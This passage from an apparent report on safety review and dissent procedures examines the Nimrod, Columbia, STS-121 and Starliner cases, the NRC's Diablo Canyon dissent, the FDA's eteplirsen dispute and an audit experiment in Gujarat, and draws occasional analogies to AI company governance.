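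His advice also entered official guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the same shortcomings. These warnings may make reviewers more alert, but QinetiQ broke rules that already applied to the Nimrod review.

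There is little evidence about results. On the twentieth anniversary of the accident, in September 2026, Defence Equipment & Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* described independent scrutiny and professional challenge as embedded in its daily work. The organisation, which handles the ministry's procurement and support, was assessing itself and offered no measurements. One of its directors also mentioned "significant resource challenges", the kind of pressure that had distracted Baber's team. Fatal fires are so rare that their absence would be weak evidence of whether scrutiny had improved. The share of safety cases that reviewers send back, and their reasons, would be a more useful measure.

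Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, had doubts about progress. In 2016 the RAF effectively grounded its six Sentry surveillance aircraft after a routine inspection found major problems with wiring and cabin-conditioning systems. At a seminar the following year, engineers discussed poor standards of wiring maintenance and the use of safety reports to intimidate managers. The grounding can support either view of progress, because the fleet should not have reached that condition, but the inspection found the problems and the RAF stopped flying the aircraft before anybody died.

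A press report copied to an aviation forum, *Nimrods had ‘critical fault’*, is a more direct sign of tougher review. According to the report, ministry inspectors found a hot-air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line while checking BAE's safety case for a later Nimrod, apparently the planned replacement. The source is weak, and the inspectors had their knowledge of what happened to XV230 to guide them as well as any new rules. But if the report is accurate, they had checked BAE's argument against the aircraft itself.

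## NASA's dissent process from Columbia to Starliner

Six years before Haddon-Cave recommended a separate regulator for British military aircraft, the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident made a similar proposal to NASA, the US space agency. They wanted the engineers who judged technical risk to have their own budget and chain of command, outside the programme that flew the shuttle. NASA set up such a structure and wrote a procedure for taking disagreements to higher management. Disputes over a shuttle launch in 2006 and a Boeing capsule in 2024 show how much these changes helped people who disagreed.

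### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

The shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during its return on 1 February, and the whole crew died.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. The day after launch, specialists reviewing the launch film saw the strike, and their chairman asked a shuttle manager to get pictures from military cameras. On the sixth day, members of the Debris Assessment Team, which was estimating the damage, made two more requests. One went by telephone through a contractor. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, emailed the other to a manager in his engineering department, asking,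 "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

The next morning, the Defense Department had begun looking for suitable cameras when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, called off the effort. NASA had made and withdrawn its request within 90 minutes. Ham had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the pictures, and all of them had said no. She didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she hadn't known its members wanted pictures.

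Notes obtained by the Board record Ham saying that NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some, but nobody had checked whether this was true. NASA later worked out for the Board that a second shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic. The two requests made on the sixth day left almost no time to establish this, but the first request might have left enough.

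### Why the engineers had to prove the danger

A contractor's manager told the Debris Assessment Team that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". Members thought the need was obvious but could not cite a rule that made pictures mandatory. They needed pictures to establish how bad the damage was, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was bad. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the burden of proof by making the engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe.

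Rocha wrote an email in which he called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and recalled NASA's "If it's not safe, say so" posters. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command and would defer to management's judgement. The next day an official in mission operations offered to pursue the pictures by another route. Rocha declined because he thought the shuttle's managers would still have to agree and would not without definitive data.

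The managers were themselves deferring to Calvin Schomburg, whom they regarded as the expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. He told them that any damage would be a maintenance problem. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam might also have hit, but nobody asked whether his expertise extended to them.

The analysts' doubts received less attention at each step up the organisation. On 24 January they gave a 40-minute briefing to a room so full that people stood in the hallway. They had estimated the damage with software called Crater, although the debris was about 400 times larger than the pieces in its database. An hour later, the manager who had heard the briefing summarised it aloud for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the charts. He said there was a lot of uncertainty, but Ham summed up the result as no threat to the flight,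 and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

Two days later Rocha himself wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue, after Boeing's analysts told him they were confident in their work. Most of the structural engineers at his centre still wanted the pictures. A dissent procedure could have kept their request under consideration, but it would not have corrected the analysis that persuaded him.

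NASA's safety staff attended the meetings and said little. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle's managers on whether to seek pictures. The safety organisations also depended on the shuttle programme for most of their money, which the Board thought weakened them as independent advisers.

### Engineers outside the project's chain of command

In slides about the Columbia accident, NASA described the debris team's dilemma as whether engineers should drop a gravely urgent request or keep pressing if managers refuse it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had recommended giving technical decisions to an independent authority, funded directly by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. This authority would decide which events counted as anomalies, and only it could waive a technical requirement.

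NASA calls its version the Technical Authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes two separate lines of authority running down from the Administrator, who heads the agency. One contains the managers who run programmes and projects, and the other includes the Technical Authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. An engineer who thinks a project manager is taking too much risk can therefore turn to a technical superior who does not work for that manager.

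A Technical Authority's direction on its own requirements binds the project. Under the rules in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a manager who disagrees with the direction can accept it or ask higher management to review it. In such cases the manager has to appeal, whereas in 2003 the engineers had to.

Other serious disagreements go through the dissenting-opinion process, which NASA renamed Formal Dissent in 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* describe how it works:

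1. An employee decides that a disagreement is serious enough for higher management and tells the decision-maker so. The choice is hers, but a mere preference for doing things differently doesn't count.
2. The two sides prepare a joint statement. It defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. They present the statement together to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present it orally with all the affected organisations in the room.
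4. Higher management decides. If the disagreement continues, the dissenter can take it up through successive levels, and NASA (2023) confirms that these include the Administrator.

In the invented coding assistant example, the joint statement would record that the company and the reviewer agreed that the assistant solved three of forty exercises, and that nobody had formally tested it with the extra software a real attacker would use. The company would write that this software made little difference in informal trials and recommend release. The reviewer would write that she had seen no results from those trials and recommend repeating the test. An executive with no technical training could see from a single page that both sides agreed on what was missing, whereas Ham had only one manager's summary of the debris analysis.

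NASA (2013) promises that dissenters will face "no suppression or retribution". This should help, but dissenters still have to work with the managers they challenged. NASA was also slow to make the Technical Authority's funding independent. Fifteen years after Columbia, NASA (2018) approved a plan to find gaps in this independent funding and to tell staff how to take a dissent to higher management, which presumably some of them didn't know.

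### Two votes against launching Discovery

In June 2006, NASA held the flight readiness review for Discovery's STS-121 mission, the second shuttle flight since the Columbia accident. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that about 20 senior officials voted "go" or "no go" at the end of the review. The two "no go" votes came from Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers three years earlier.

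Scolese and O'Connor were worried about the ice-frost ramps, 37 pieces of foam on the external fuel tank, and wanted NASA to redesign them before the flight. Engineers believed that no piece heavier than 0.2 pounds would come off, but they couldn't prove it. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a joint propulsion group from three NASA centres that also considered the risk unacceptable. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally classified as an unacceptable risk.

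However, neither man tried to stop the launch. Both wrote by hand on the launch certificate that they did not oppose Administrator Michael Griffin's decision to proceed (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They thought the foam threatened the shuttle but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle collected them. But the rescue shuttle might well have had the same kind of ramps, which weakened their argument.

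Griffin gave several reasons for overruling them. He agreed that the crew would have a refuge, but he rejected the "probable/catastrophic" rating that many engineers gave the ramps, in a statement quoted in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006). He also had to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and Spaceflight Now quotes him as saying this would mean taking "some programmatic risks".

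The obvious alternative, a redesigned ramp, had also done badly in testing. Spaceflight Now reports that a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam. The result was a good reason not to rush the new ramps into service, but it did not prove that the old ones were safe enough to fly.

NASA's head, Griffin, had announced in April that Discovery would fly with the old ramps, according to SpaceNews. Scolese and O'Connor opposed the plan then and voted against it in June, despite Griffin's public commitment to it. They may have softened their position by adding that they didn't oppose his decision, but the distinction they drew between risk to the shuttle and risk to the crew is real, and they explained it openly.

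A written record is useful when people later disagree about what a dissenter meant. John Shannon, a shuttle manager, told reporters that the media had "mis-characterized" the objections "a little bit". Spaceflight Now quoted him as saying that nearly everyone agreed once Griffin had gone through the case for flying. *NASA's Chief Engineer, Safety Officer Weigh in on STS-121 Launch Decision* reproduced the two dissenters' own statement, which said that NASA should redesign the ramps first, so readers could compare it with Shannon's account.

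### Why Discovery's safe return didn't settle the argument

Discovery flew in July and landed safely, but this was only slight evidence that Griffin had been right. "Probable" described the chance of a catastrophe over the 17 flights then remaining in the shuttle programme, not on this one flight (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that pessimists put the chance of a catastrophe over all 17 flights at 50 per cent and optimists put it at 5 per cent. If every flight is equally risky, the pessimists give each flight about a 96 per cent chance of being safe (the seventeenth root of 0.5), and the optimists give it 99.7 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should be about 51 per cent confident in the optimists after one safe flight (0.997 / (0.997 + 0.96)).

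Even 17 safe flights would raise that confidence only to about 66 per cent. NASA also meant to introduce better ramps within several flights, so the later flights would have tested different hardware. Measuring how much foam the ramps lost on each launch would have been more informative than recording whether the shuttle survived.

The other part of the dispute was how much risk to a shuttle NASA should accept to finish the station on time. No flight could have settled that question, and an Administrator may reasonably disagree with his safety chief about it.

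### Bringing Starliner back empty

Starliner is a Boeing capsule built to carry astronauts to the space station under NASA's Commercial Crew Program. Its first crewed flight launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, and NASA had planned for the test to last eight to fourteen days. As the capsule approached the station, thruster problems left it unable to manoeuvre properly, but the crew and controllers regained control before docking.

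NASA and Boeing then spent the summer investigating whether the two astronauts could safely return in Starliner. Boeing said publicly that it was confident they could. After reviewing flight data and testing on the ground, NASA decided not to bring them back in it. Starliner landed without them in September, and they came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the empty capsule had another propulsion failure on the way down and landed without its full protection against further faults. Because it did land, Wilmore and Williams might well have survived the trip. But the new failure supports the people who had doubted the propulsion system, and they would have been right to want a bigger safety margin even if nothing had failed.

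The decision was cautious, but NASA's later investigation found serious faults in how people had argued about it. The agency chartered an independent team in February 2025 and published the team's findings a year later. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that investigators heard accounts of yelling in meetings, people berating safety engineers, and dissent being ignored. Roberto (2026), who has also studied the Columbia accident, quotes a passage saying that leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the joint team.

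Roberto thinks many of the same problems lay behind both missions. The similarities are strong, but the pressure on staff differed. Columbia's management team met only five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings. Starliner's staff felt overwhelmed by frequent meetings, according to Scientific American, and complained about access to data. People outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded, and engineers who are independent of a programme can do little to review it without its data.

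The burden of proof had also changed. Columbia's managers demanded proof of danger, whereas in 2024 some of NASA's leaders concentrated on proving that Starliner was fit to fly, according to Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight. Proving safety is the right task in principle, but leaders who badly want to succeed may treat each objection as an obstacle and stop looking for evidence that they are wrong. The counter-cases in the review of Google DeepMind's safety case were meant to prevent this.

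NASA had also deliberately supervised Boeing lightly. Aerospace America quotes Isaacman as saying that this left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently.

The published report is 312 pages long, with some parts blacked out at Boeing's direction, according to The Space Review. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only when it released the report. NASA's inspector general found that the classification had taken 21 months and blamed ambiguous mishap-reporting rules for delaying important steps in the evaluation.

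### Who answers for the decision

In 2003 it was hard to say who had denied the engineers the pictures they wanted. Ham believed that nobody with a requirement for the pictures had asked for them. When she cancelled an earlier request, the Debris Assessment Team mistakenly thought this was a final answer to its own. In 2006 anyone could find out who had opposed the launch, why they had opposed it, and that Griffin had gone ahead anyway. If foam had destroyed Discovery, he could not have claimed that nobody warned him. This gives an official a strong reason to examine an objection carefully, even if he then rejects it.

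But Scolese and O'Connor were unusually well placed to object. They ran their own offices at headquarters, and signing the launch certificate was part of their job. Rocha would have had to go over the heads of several managers. STS-121 is therefore weak evidence about whether an engineer of his rank would use the process. The Starliner findings are discouraging, because an engineer who has seen a colleague berated for raising a problem may decide not to file a formal dissent.

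The separate lines of authority also meet at the Administrator, who has his own goals. Griffin needed to complete the station by 2010. In 2024 NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and Isaacman said the agency had let that aim influence its engineering decisions. An Administrator who hears a dissenter's appeal isn't bound by the project's budget and schedule, but the agency's wider plans can still influence the decision. The same is true of an AI company's chief executive when a safety team appeals to them to stop a launch.

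## Dissent procedures at the US nuclear and medicines regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the FDA both have written procedures for officials who dissent from a decision. At a regulator, a company makes the safety argument and officials review it, so an official who dissents is telling her colleagues that they accepted an argument they should have rejected. This differs from formal dissent at NASA, where an engineer objects to a mission that her own agency wants to fly. At both the NRC and the FDA, the first person to rule on the dissent may be the head of the office that made the disputed decision.

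### Objecting before and after the NRC decides

The NRC has one dissent procedure for drafts and another for finished decisions. Under the first, called non-concurrence, an employee who helped to write or review a draft can refuse to agree to it and put her reasons in writing. Once the agency has an official position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion under a directive from the NRC (2023). If her non-concurrence fails, she can raise the same concern this way after the agency issues the document.

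An objection to a draft has the advantage that nobody has acted on the decision yet. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which the procedure for objecting after a decision was badly suited to the problem. One of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with a single generator, but the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals.

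Under its 2023 rules, the NRC aims to decide such a filing within 135 business days, or about 27 weeks. At that pace, a 62-day permission would expire long before the agency answered the objection. Senior officials can act sooner if they think a filing shows an immediate danger.

### How a Differing Professional Opinion proceeds

The directive sets out these stages:

1. **Filing.** The employee normally discusses the matter with managers first. She then describes the agency's position, her own view and the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may suggest people for the panel.
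2. **Screening.** A programme manager checks within 10 business days whether the filing qualifies. The manager may also spend up to 10 more trying to settle the dispute informally.
3. **Panel.** The panel normally has three members, including one from the employee's list if she supplied one. The chair usually comes from an office not involved in the decision and can't be the employee's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
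4. **Report.** The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. It then examines records, interviews people and reports its conclusions, ideally within 75 business days.
5. **Decision.** The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's report is not binding.
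6. **Appeal.** The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the Executive Director for Operations, who runs most of the NRC's staff, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The target for an answer is 77 business days, and the answer is final.
7. **Publication.** If the employee asks, managers consider releasing the file, with or without redactions. A summary goes into the NRC's public weekly report only if the file is public.

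The agreed summary in the fourth stage protects well against an objection being softened, because the NRC employee can check that the panel has understood her. Columbia's engineers did not get that chance with their managers. The panel must also ignore her qualifications and possible motives. However, if she discovers a related problem during the review, she may have to file again.

The fifth stage is the weakest because the office head can reject the panel's advice, and accepting the dissent means admitting that the office made a mistake. The office head also makes the final decision on which parts of the file the public may see. An appeal takes the dispute to someone with less at stake, but going through every stage would take about ten and a half months even if everyone meets the targets.

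An NRC employee who fears exposure can ask a manager to file on her behalf without naming her. The NRC does not accept completely anonymous filings under this procedure. Its panels have to question the dissenter, which would be hard to do if nobody knew who she was.

### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), sent the agency a new study of the local geology. According to Peck's filing, published as the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the company concluded that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake". A plant must still be able to shut down safely after shaking of that strength.

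Peck began with a non-concurrence in 2012 and filed a Differing Professional Opinion on 19 July 2013. He had found two problems, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*. PG&E had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and some of its other evaluations used methods and assumptions the NRC did not accept. Peck argued that the plant needed a licence amendment and that the reactors should stay closed in the meantime, according to New Times, a local newspaper.

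The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* reports that he noted no immediate or significant safety problem. He argued that a plant operating outside the limits assumed in its licence has smaller safety margins, and that operating this way had contributed to nuclear accidents elsewhere.

The NRC held that Diablo Canyon's licence already covered the strongest shaking the Shoreline fault could produce. The panel ruled against Peck, and so did the agency in its final decision in September 2014. Much of the dispute was about what the licence required. Two engineers could accept the same estimate of ground shaking and still disagree about whether PG&E had to amend its licence before running the reactors. Peck wanted the company to amend it first, which would have kept the burden of proof on the operator.

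Opinions differ on how well the NRC treated Peck. In *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014), the campaign group Friends of the Earth accused the agency of suppressing his report for over a year and brushing his warning aside. In *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations. His account deserves more weight, since he had lost the argument and had little reason to praise the process. But he still worked for the NRC, where he had become an instructor.

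The secrecy is harder to defend. Peck had asked the NRC to publish his dissent, but the public learned of it from the Associated Press while the file was still closed to the public, as Friends of the Earth's *Diablo Canyon secret document details federal safety alarm* (2014) records. Confidentiality can protect a panel from outside pressure, but here it also kept people living near the plant from knowing that the agency's own inspector thought the reactors were operating outside their licence.

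Emails in NRC's *DPO Case File* (2014) show that staff hurried on 10 September to put the file, including the agency's answer, online because they expected public interest that day. Peck had filed nearly fourteen months earlier.

### How often do NRC dissents succeed?

Formal dissents at the NRC are rare. The NRC's chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that ends at 25 a year, which is few for an agency that produces so many technical documents. Differing Professional Opinions are probably rarer still. Peck filed his in July 2013, and its file number, 2013-002, suggests that it was only the second that year.

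The directive requires the programme manager to track every filing but does not require the agency to publish how many succeed. Even an official success rate could understate how often dissenters win, because those who win during informal settlement withdraw their filings. In a hypothetical example, twenty employees file, six persuade the agency in the first few weeks and withdraw, and the panel process changes the agency's position in two of the other fourteen cases. The success rate among formal decisions would be 14 per cent, although 40 per cent of those who filed would have obtained a change.

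Colleagues may get an even gloomier impression, because the NRC keeps withdrawn files off the programme's internal website. Staff who look there would find the two later successes and the twelve failures, but not the six early successes. The agency could correct this by publishing an annual count of all filings and their outcomes, including settlements, without identifying anyone.

Fear of reprisal has long been a concern. In June 2018 the NRC completed a study of reprisal and the "chilling effect", which it defines as a reasonable perception that management suppresses, discourages or punishes differing views. It used the study, along with staff surveys, when it revised the directive. In 2019 it collected staff complaints about both procedures and drafted recommendations to address the most common ones. An earlier review, NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, advised managers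 to say clearly what they expected of non-concurrence.

The 2023 rules forbid retaliation and prohibit counting a dissent against an employee in a performance appraisal. Supervisors may still pursue an "unrelated personnel action" against someone who has dissented. They need that power because filing a dissent shouldn't protect an employee from discipline for something else, but it can also lead to disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals.

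In October 2025 the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC match its response to the safety significance of each dissent, so that dissents do not take up disproportionate resources. The NRC had partly done this in 2023, when it introduced the informal settlement stage and a group of experts who can suggest a larger or smaller panel.

The proposal is sensible for disagreements over wording, but the two sides often disagree about how significant a problem is. Peck reported no immediate danger, so a manager might have classified his filing as minor, even though it questioned whether two reactors should be running. Someone outside the office that made the decision should therefore set the scale of the response.

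### Eteplirsen and the trial of twelve patients

The most revealing dispute at the FDA concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from damage. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and thirties. The company Sarepta designed eteplirsen to help about 13 per cent of patients make a shortened but partly working form of dystrophin.

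Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, describes the main trial in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). It had twelve patients, four on a placebo and four on each of two doses. After 24 weeks the placebo group also received the drug. The trial failed on its main measure, the distance patients could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years, the treated boys' condition was not distinguishable from that of untreated patients elsewhere.

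Sarepta therefore relied on dystrophin. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a change in a laboratory measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. A 2013 article had reported large increases in the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin, but the results looked much weaker when three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which patients had received the drug. After 180 weeks, a better test found an average of only 0.93 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin. Not all of that was new protein, and only three patients had usable samples from before treatment.

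On 25 April 2016, an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Members voted simultaneously, so they are unlikely to have copied one another. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. They may have understood better than the scientists what a delay would mean for families, but they were less able to judge the laboratory tests.

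### Woodcock overrules her reviewers

Janet Woodcock directed the FDA's drug centre and had the authority to approve eteplirsen herself. The review team unanimously opposed approval. So did Ellis Unger, who was two levels below Woodcock and ran the office that would normally have made the decision.

Woodcock accepted that the trial had serious flaws but did not want to hold them against the patients. She told the committee that regulators concentrate on avoiding the approval of useless drugs and give little thought to refusing one that works, the mistake that most harms patients with a fatal disease. No earlier drug had raised dystrophin, so nobody had established how much was enough. Accelerated approval would also require Sarepta to run another trial. Unger replied that a possible benefit was not a reasonably likely one. He also warned that approval could give families false hope, lead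 them to abandon other treatments and weaken the incentive to develop better drugs.

They disagreed about both the evidence and how much harm each mistake would do. For example, if refusing a drug that works does 10 units of harm and approving a useless one does 2, approval is better whenever the chance that the drug works exceeds 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17 per cent. If both mistakes do 10 units, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. Two officials who both put the chance at 30 per cent could therefore reach opposite decisions. A panel of scientists could improve that estimate but could not settle how to weigh the harms. The law did not settle this either, because no regulation defined "reasonably likely".

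The way Woodcock ran the review made disagreement less useful. She had been leaning towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, before she had seen even drafts of the team's final reviews, she told the team she had reached a different conclusion. When she circulated her draft decision in July, only three people commented, and only one criticised its reasoning in detail.

One reviewer, who asked the FDA's dispute board for anonymity, knew the scientific literature in the draft very well and could have contributed a good deal, but said nothing because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. She had not persuaded the reviewer, who by this account stayed silent because objecting seemed futile, not out of fear. A promise of protection from reprisal would do little for someone in that position. Woodcock could have done more by waiting for the written reviews before announcing her view.

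### The dispute board and the commissioner

Unger appealed on 18 July. The FDA's drug centre could appoint a special panel to examine the science, but he and Woodcock agreed to skip that step. The panel's review could have taken another 50 business days, and Woodcock would have made the final decision again. The appeal went instead to an agency-wide board chaired by Borio. The board's job was to check the process.

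The board concluded that Unger had had an adequate opportunity to present his views, as he had conceded, and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence. It therefore advised the commissioner, Robert Califf, not to send the dispute back to her. But it found her early involvement "troubling" and feared that it had discouraged debate among the staff.

The board also noticed a gap in the rules. The agency-wide appeal was designed to follow a review of the scientific disagreement within the drug centre, but the only person there who had reviewed it was Woodcock, one of the two parties. The board urged Califf to review the science thoroughly or appoint a panel of experts, including people from other parts of the FDA. Borio added her own opinion that the evidence did not support approval, partly because the doses were probably too low.

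Califf did neither, and in his decision of 16 September he deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved, and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. Pink Sheet also reports that Unger and Borio both bluntly criticised a draft he had circulated beforehand. According to BioPharma Dive, Califf rejected the suggestion that Woodcock had given in to patients or the press, and considered her close involvement normal for her management style.

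His best reason was that he was a political appointee, and Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* reports that he did not want somebody in that position interfering in drug approvals. This principle is valuable because a commissioner who overrules career officials on one drug for good reasons may be followed by one who does it for bad reasons.

But Unger, the review team and Woodcock were all career officials, so respect for career staff was no reason for Califf to believe one over another. If he lacked the expertise to choose, he could have consulted the expert panel, whose members had no part in the dispute, without imposing his own scientific opinion. Instead, he deferred to Woodcock, who had the most authority of those involved.

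### What happened after the approval

The FDA approved eteplirsen. It also required a new trial, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The trial was central to Woodcock's argument, because she had defended early approval partly by saying that later studies would correct mistakes.

Sarepta did not carry out the eteplirsen trial on time. The company later sought approval for golodirsen, a related drug, based on the same kind of dystrophin measurement. According to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*, Unger objected again and also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. Peter Stein, of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, granted Sarepta's appeal but pointed out that the eteplirsen trial was overdue.

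The delay weakens the case for accepting more uncertainty at the start, because families had to keep deciding whether to use eteplirsen without the results that were supposed to guide them. The delay is not evidence that the drug doesn't work. An approval of this kind needs a deadline that the regulator is willing to enforce.

### Who picks the panel and who decides

The two agencies' rules for scientific panels look alike, but their appeals differ.

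| | NRC panel and appeal | FDA drug centre's panel | FDA agency-wide appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | Programme manager, with the enforcement director, the decision-maker and the dissenter | Centre director appoints the chair; one member comes from the dissenter's list | Standing board chaired by the chief scientist |
| What they examine | The technical or policy dispute | The scientific dispute | Whether the centre handled the dispute properly |
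| Who decides | Office head, then the Executive Director or the commissioners | Centre director | Commissioner |

The NRC's arrangement is better for a junior employee. She can help shape the panel, and she can appeal to a senior official who is free to reconsider the substance. At the FDA's drug centre, the director helps decide whether a dispute is serious enough for a panel, appoints its chair and makes the final decision. This works tolerably well when the director is settling a dispute between two subordinates, but not when the director is a party to it.

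A small change would have covered Unger's case. When the centre director made the disputed decision, someone outside the centre could appoint the scientific panel and receive its report. The same rule would suit an AI company whose chief executive both makes a launch decision and hears objections to it.

Both agencies released much of the argument, though most of it only after they had decided. The NRC published Peck's file, and the FDA's approval documents for eteplirsen include Borio's memorandum and Unger's appeal. Readers can see what the dissenters claimed and how their superiors answered, which is far more than OpenAI published about the GPT-4o testers.

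### Do these procedures wear dissenters down?

A sceptic could say that formal dissent procedures mainly let an agency wear down its critics politely. Peck spent parts of three years on two procedures and lost both times. Unger wrote a 27-page appeal to a board that had no power to rule on his main argument. At least two members of the eteplirsen review team had left the FDA or were leaving, and a colleague linked this both to how the centre made the decision and to outside pressure. A manager can also cite a completed procedure as proof that the agency listened, even if nobody seriously considered changing course.

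The NRC reduces the burden of dissenting by letting employees prepare a dissent during working hours, although they must agree on the amount of time with a supervisor. When staff send the commissioners a document that a dissent relates to, they must include the dissent file. The commissioners can then see that somebody disagreed and read why, when they might otherwise have received a unanimous recommendation.

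The record can be useful even when the dissenter loses. Unger's appeal made it much easier for outsiders to learn how small the dystrophin increase was and that the reviewers had stopped commenting. His later objection to golodirsen shows that such a record does not guarantee a different result, but the officials handling that application could consult a detailed account of the earlier argument.

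Unger and his colleagues had more influence before the eteplirsen decision than after it. In late May 2016 Woodcock had a draft approval based mainly on the flawed twelve-patient trial. They urged her to wait for muscle samples from a newer study, and on 3 June she asked Sarepta for the data. The samples gave the only dystrophin results that both sides accepted as coming from an adequate and well-controlled study. Dystrophin had increased by an average of about 0.3 per cent of the normal level, which Woodcock found disappointing but sufficient. The formal appeal in July changed neither the evidence nor the decision.

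## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: the Gujarat audit trial and AI audit laws

Sarepta could not replace the FDA reviewers who opposed eteplirsen, because they worked for the government, but a company that hires its own auditor can switch to a friendlier one. An auditor who might lose next year's contract over a harsh report may give way without any argument. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when clients lose the power to replace their auditors, using a two-year field experiment among industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

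### How Gujarat's plants bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, because inspections did not seem to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

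The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Plants still shopped for lenient auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At such prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

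Duflo and colleagues checked the reports by having other technicians measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, presumably because a plant that looked very clean would have attracted attention.

Reporting a reading nobody took differs from the deference of reviewers who trusted a Nobel laureate's manuscript, because the auditor does not believe that the plant's managers know better.

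### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

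A 20 per cent rate of checking is hard to evade repeatedly. An audit team could audit up to fifteen plants a year. If it invented one reading at each, and each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one invented reading would be rechecked was about 96 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

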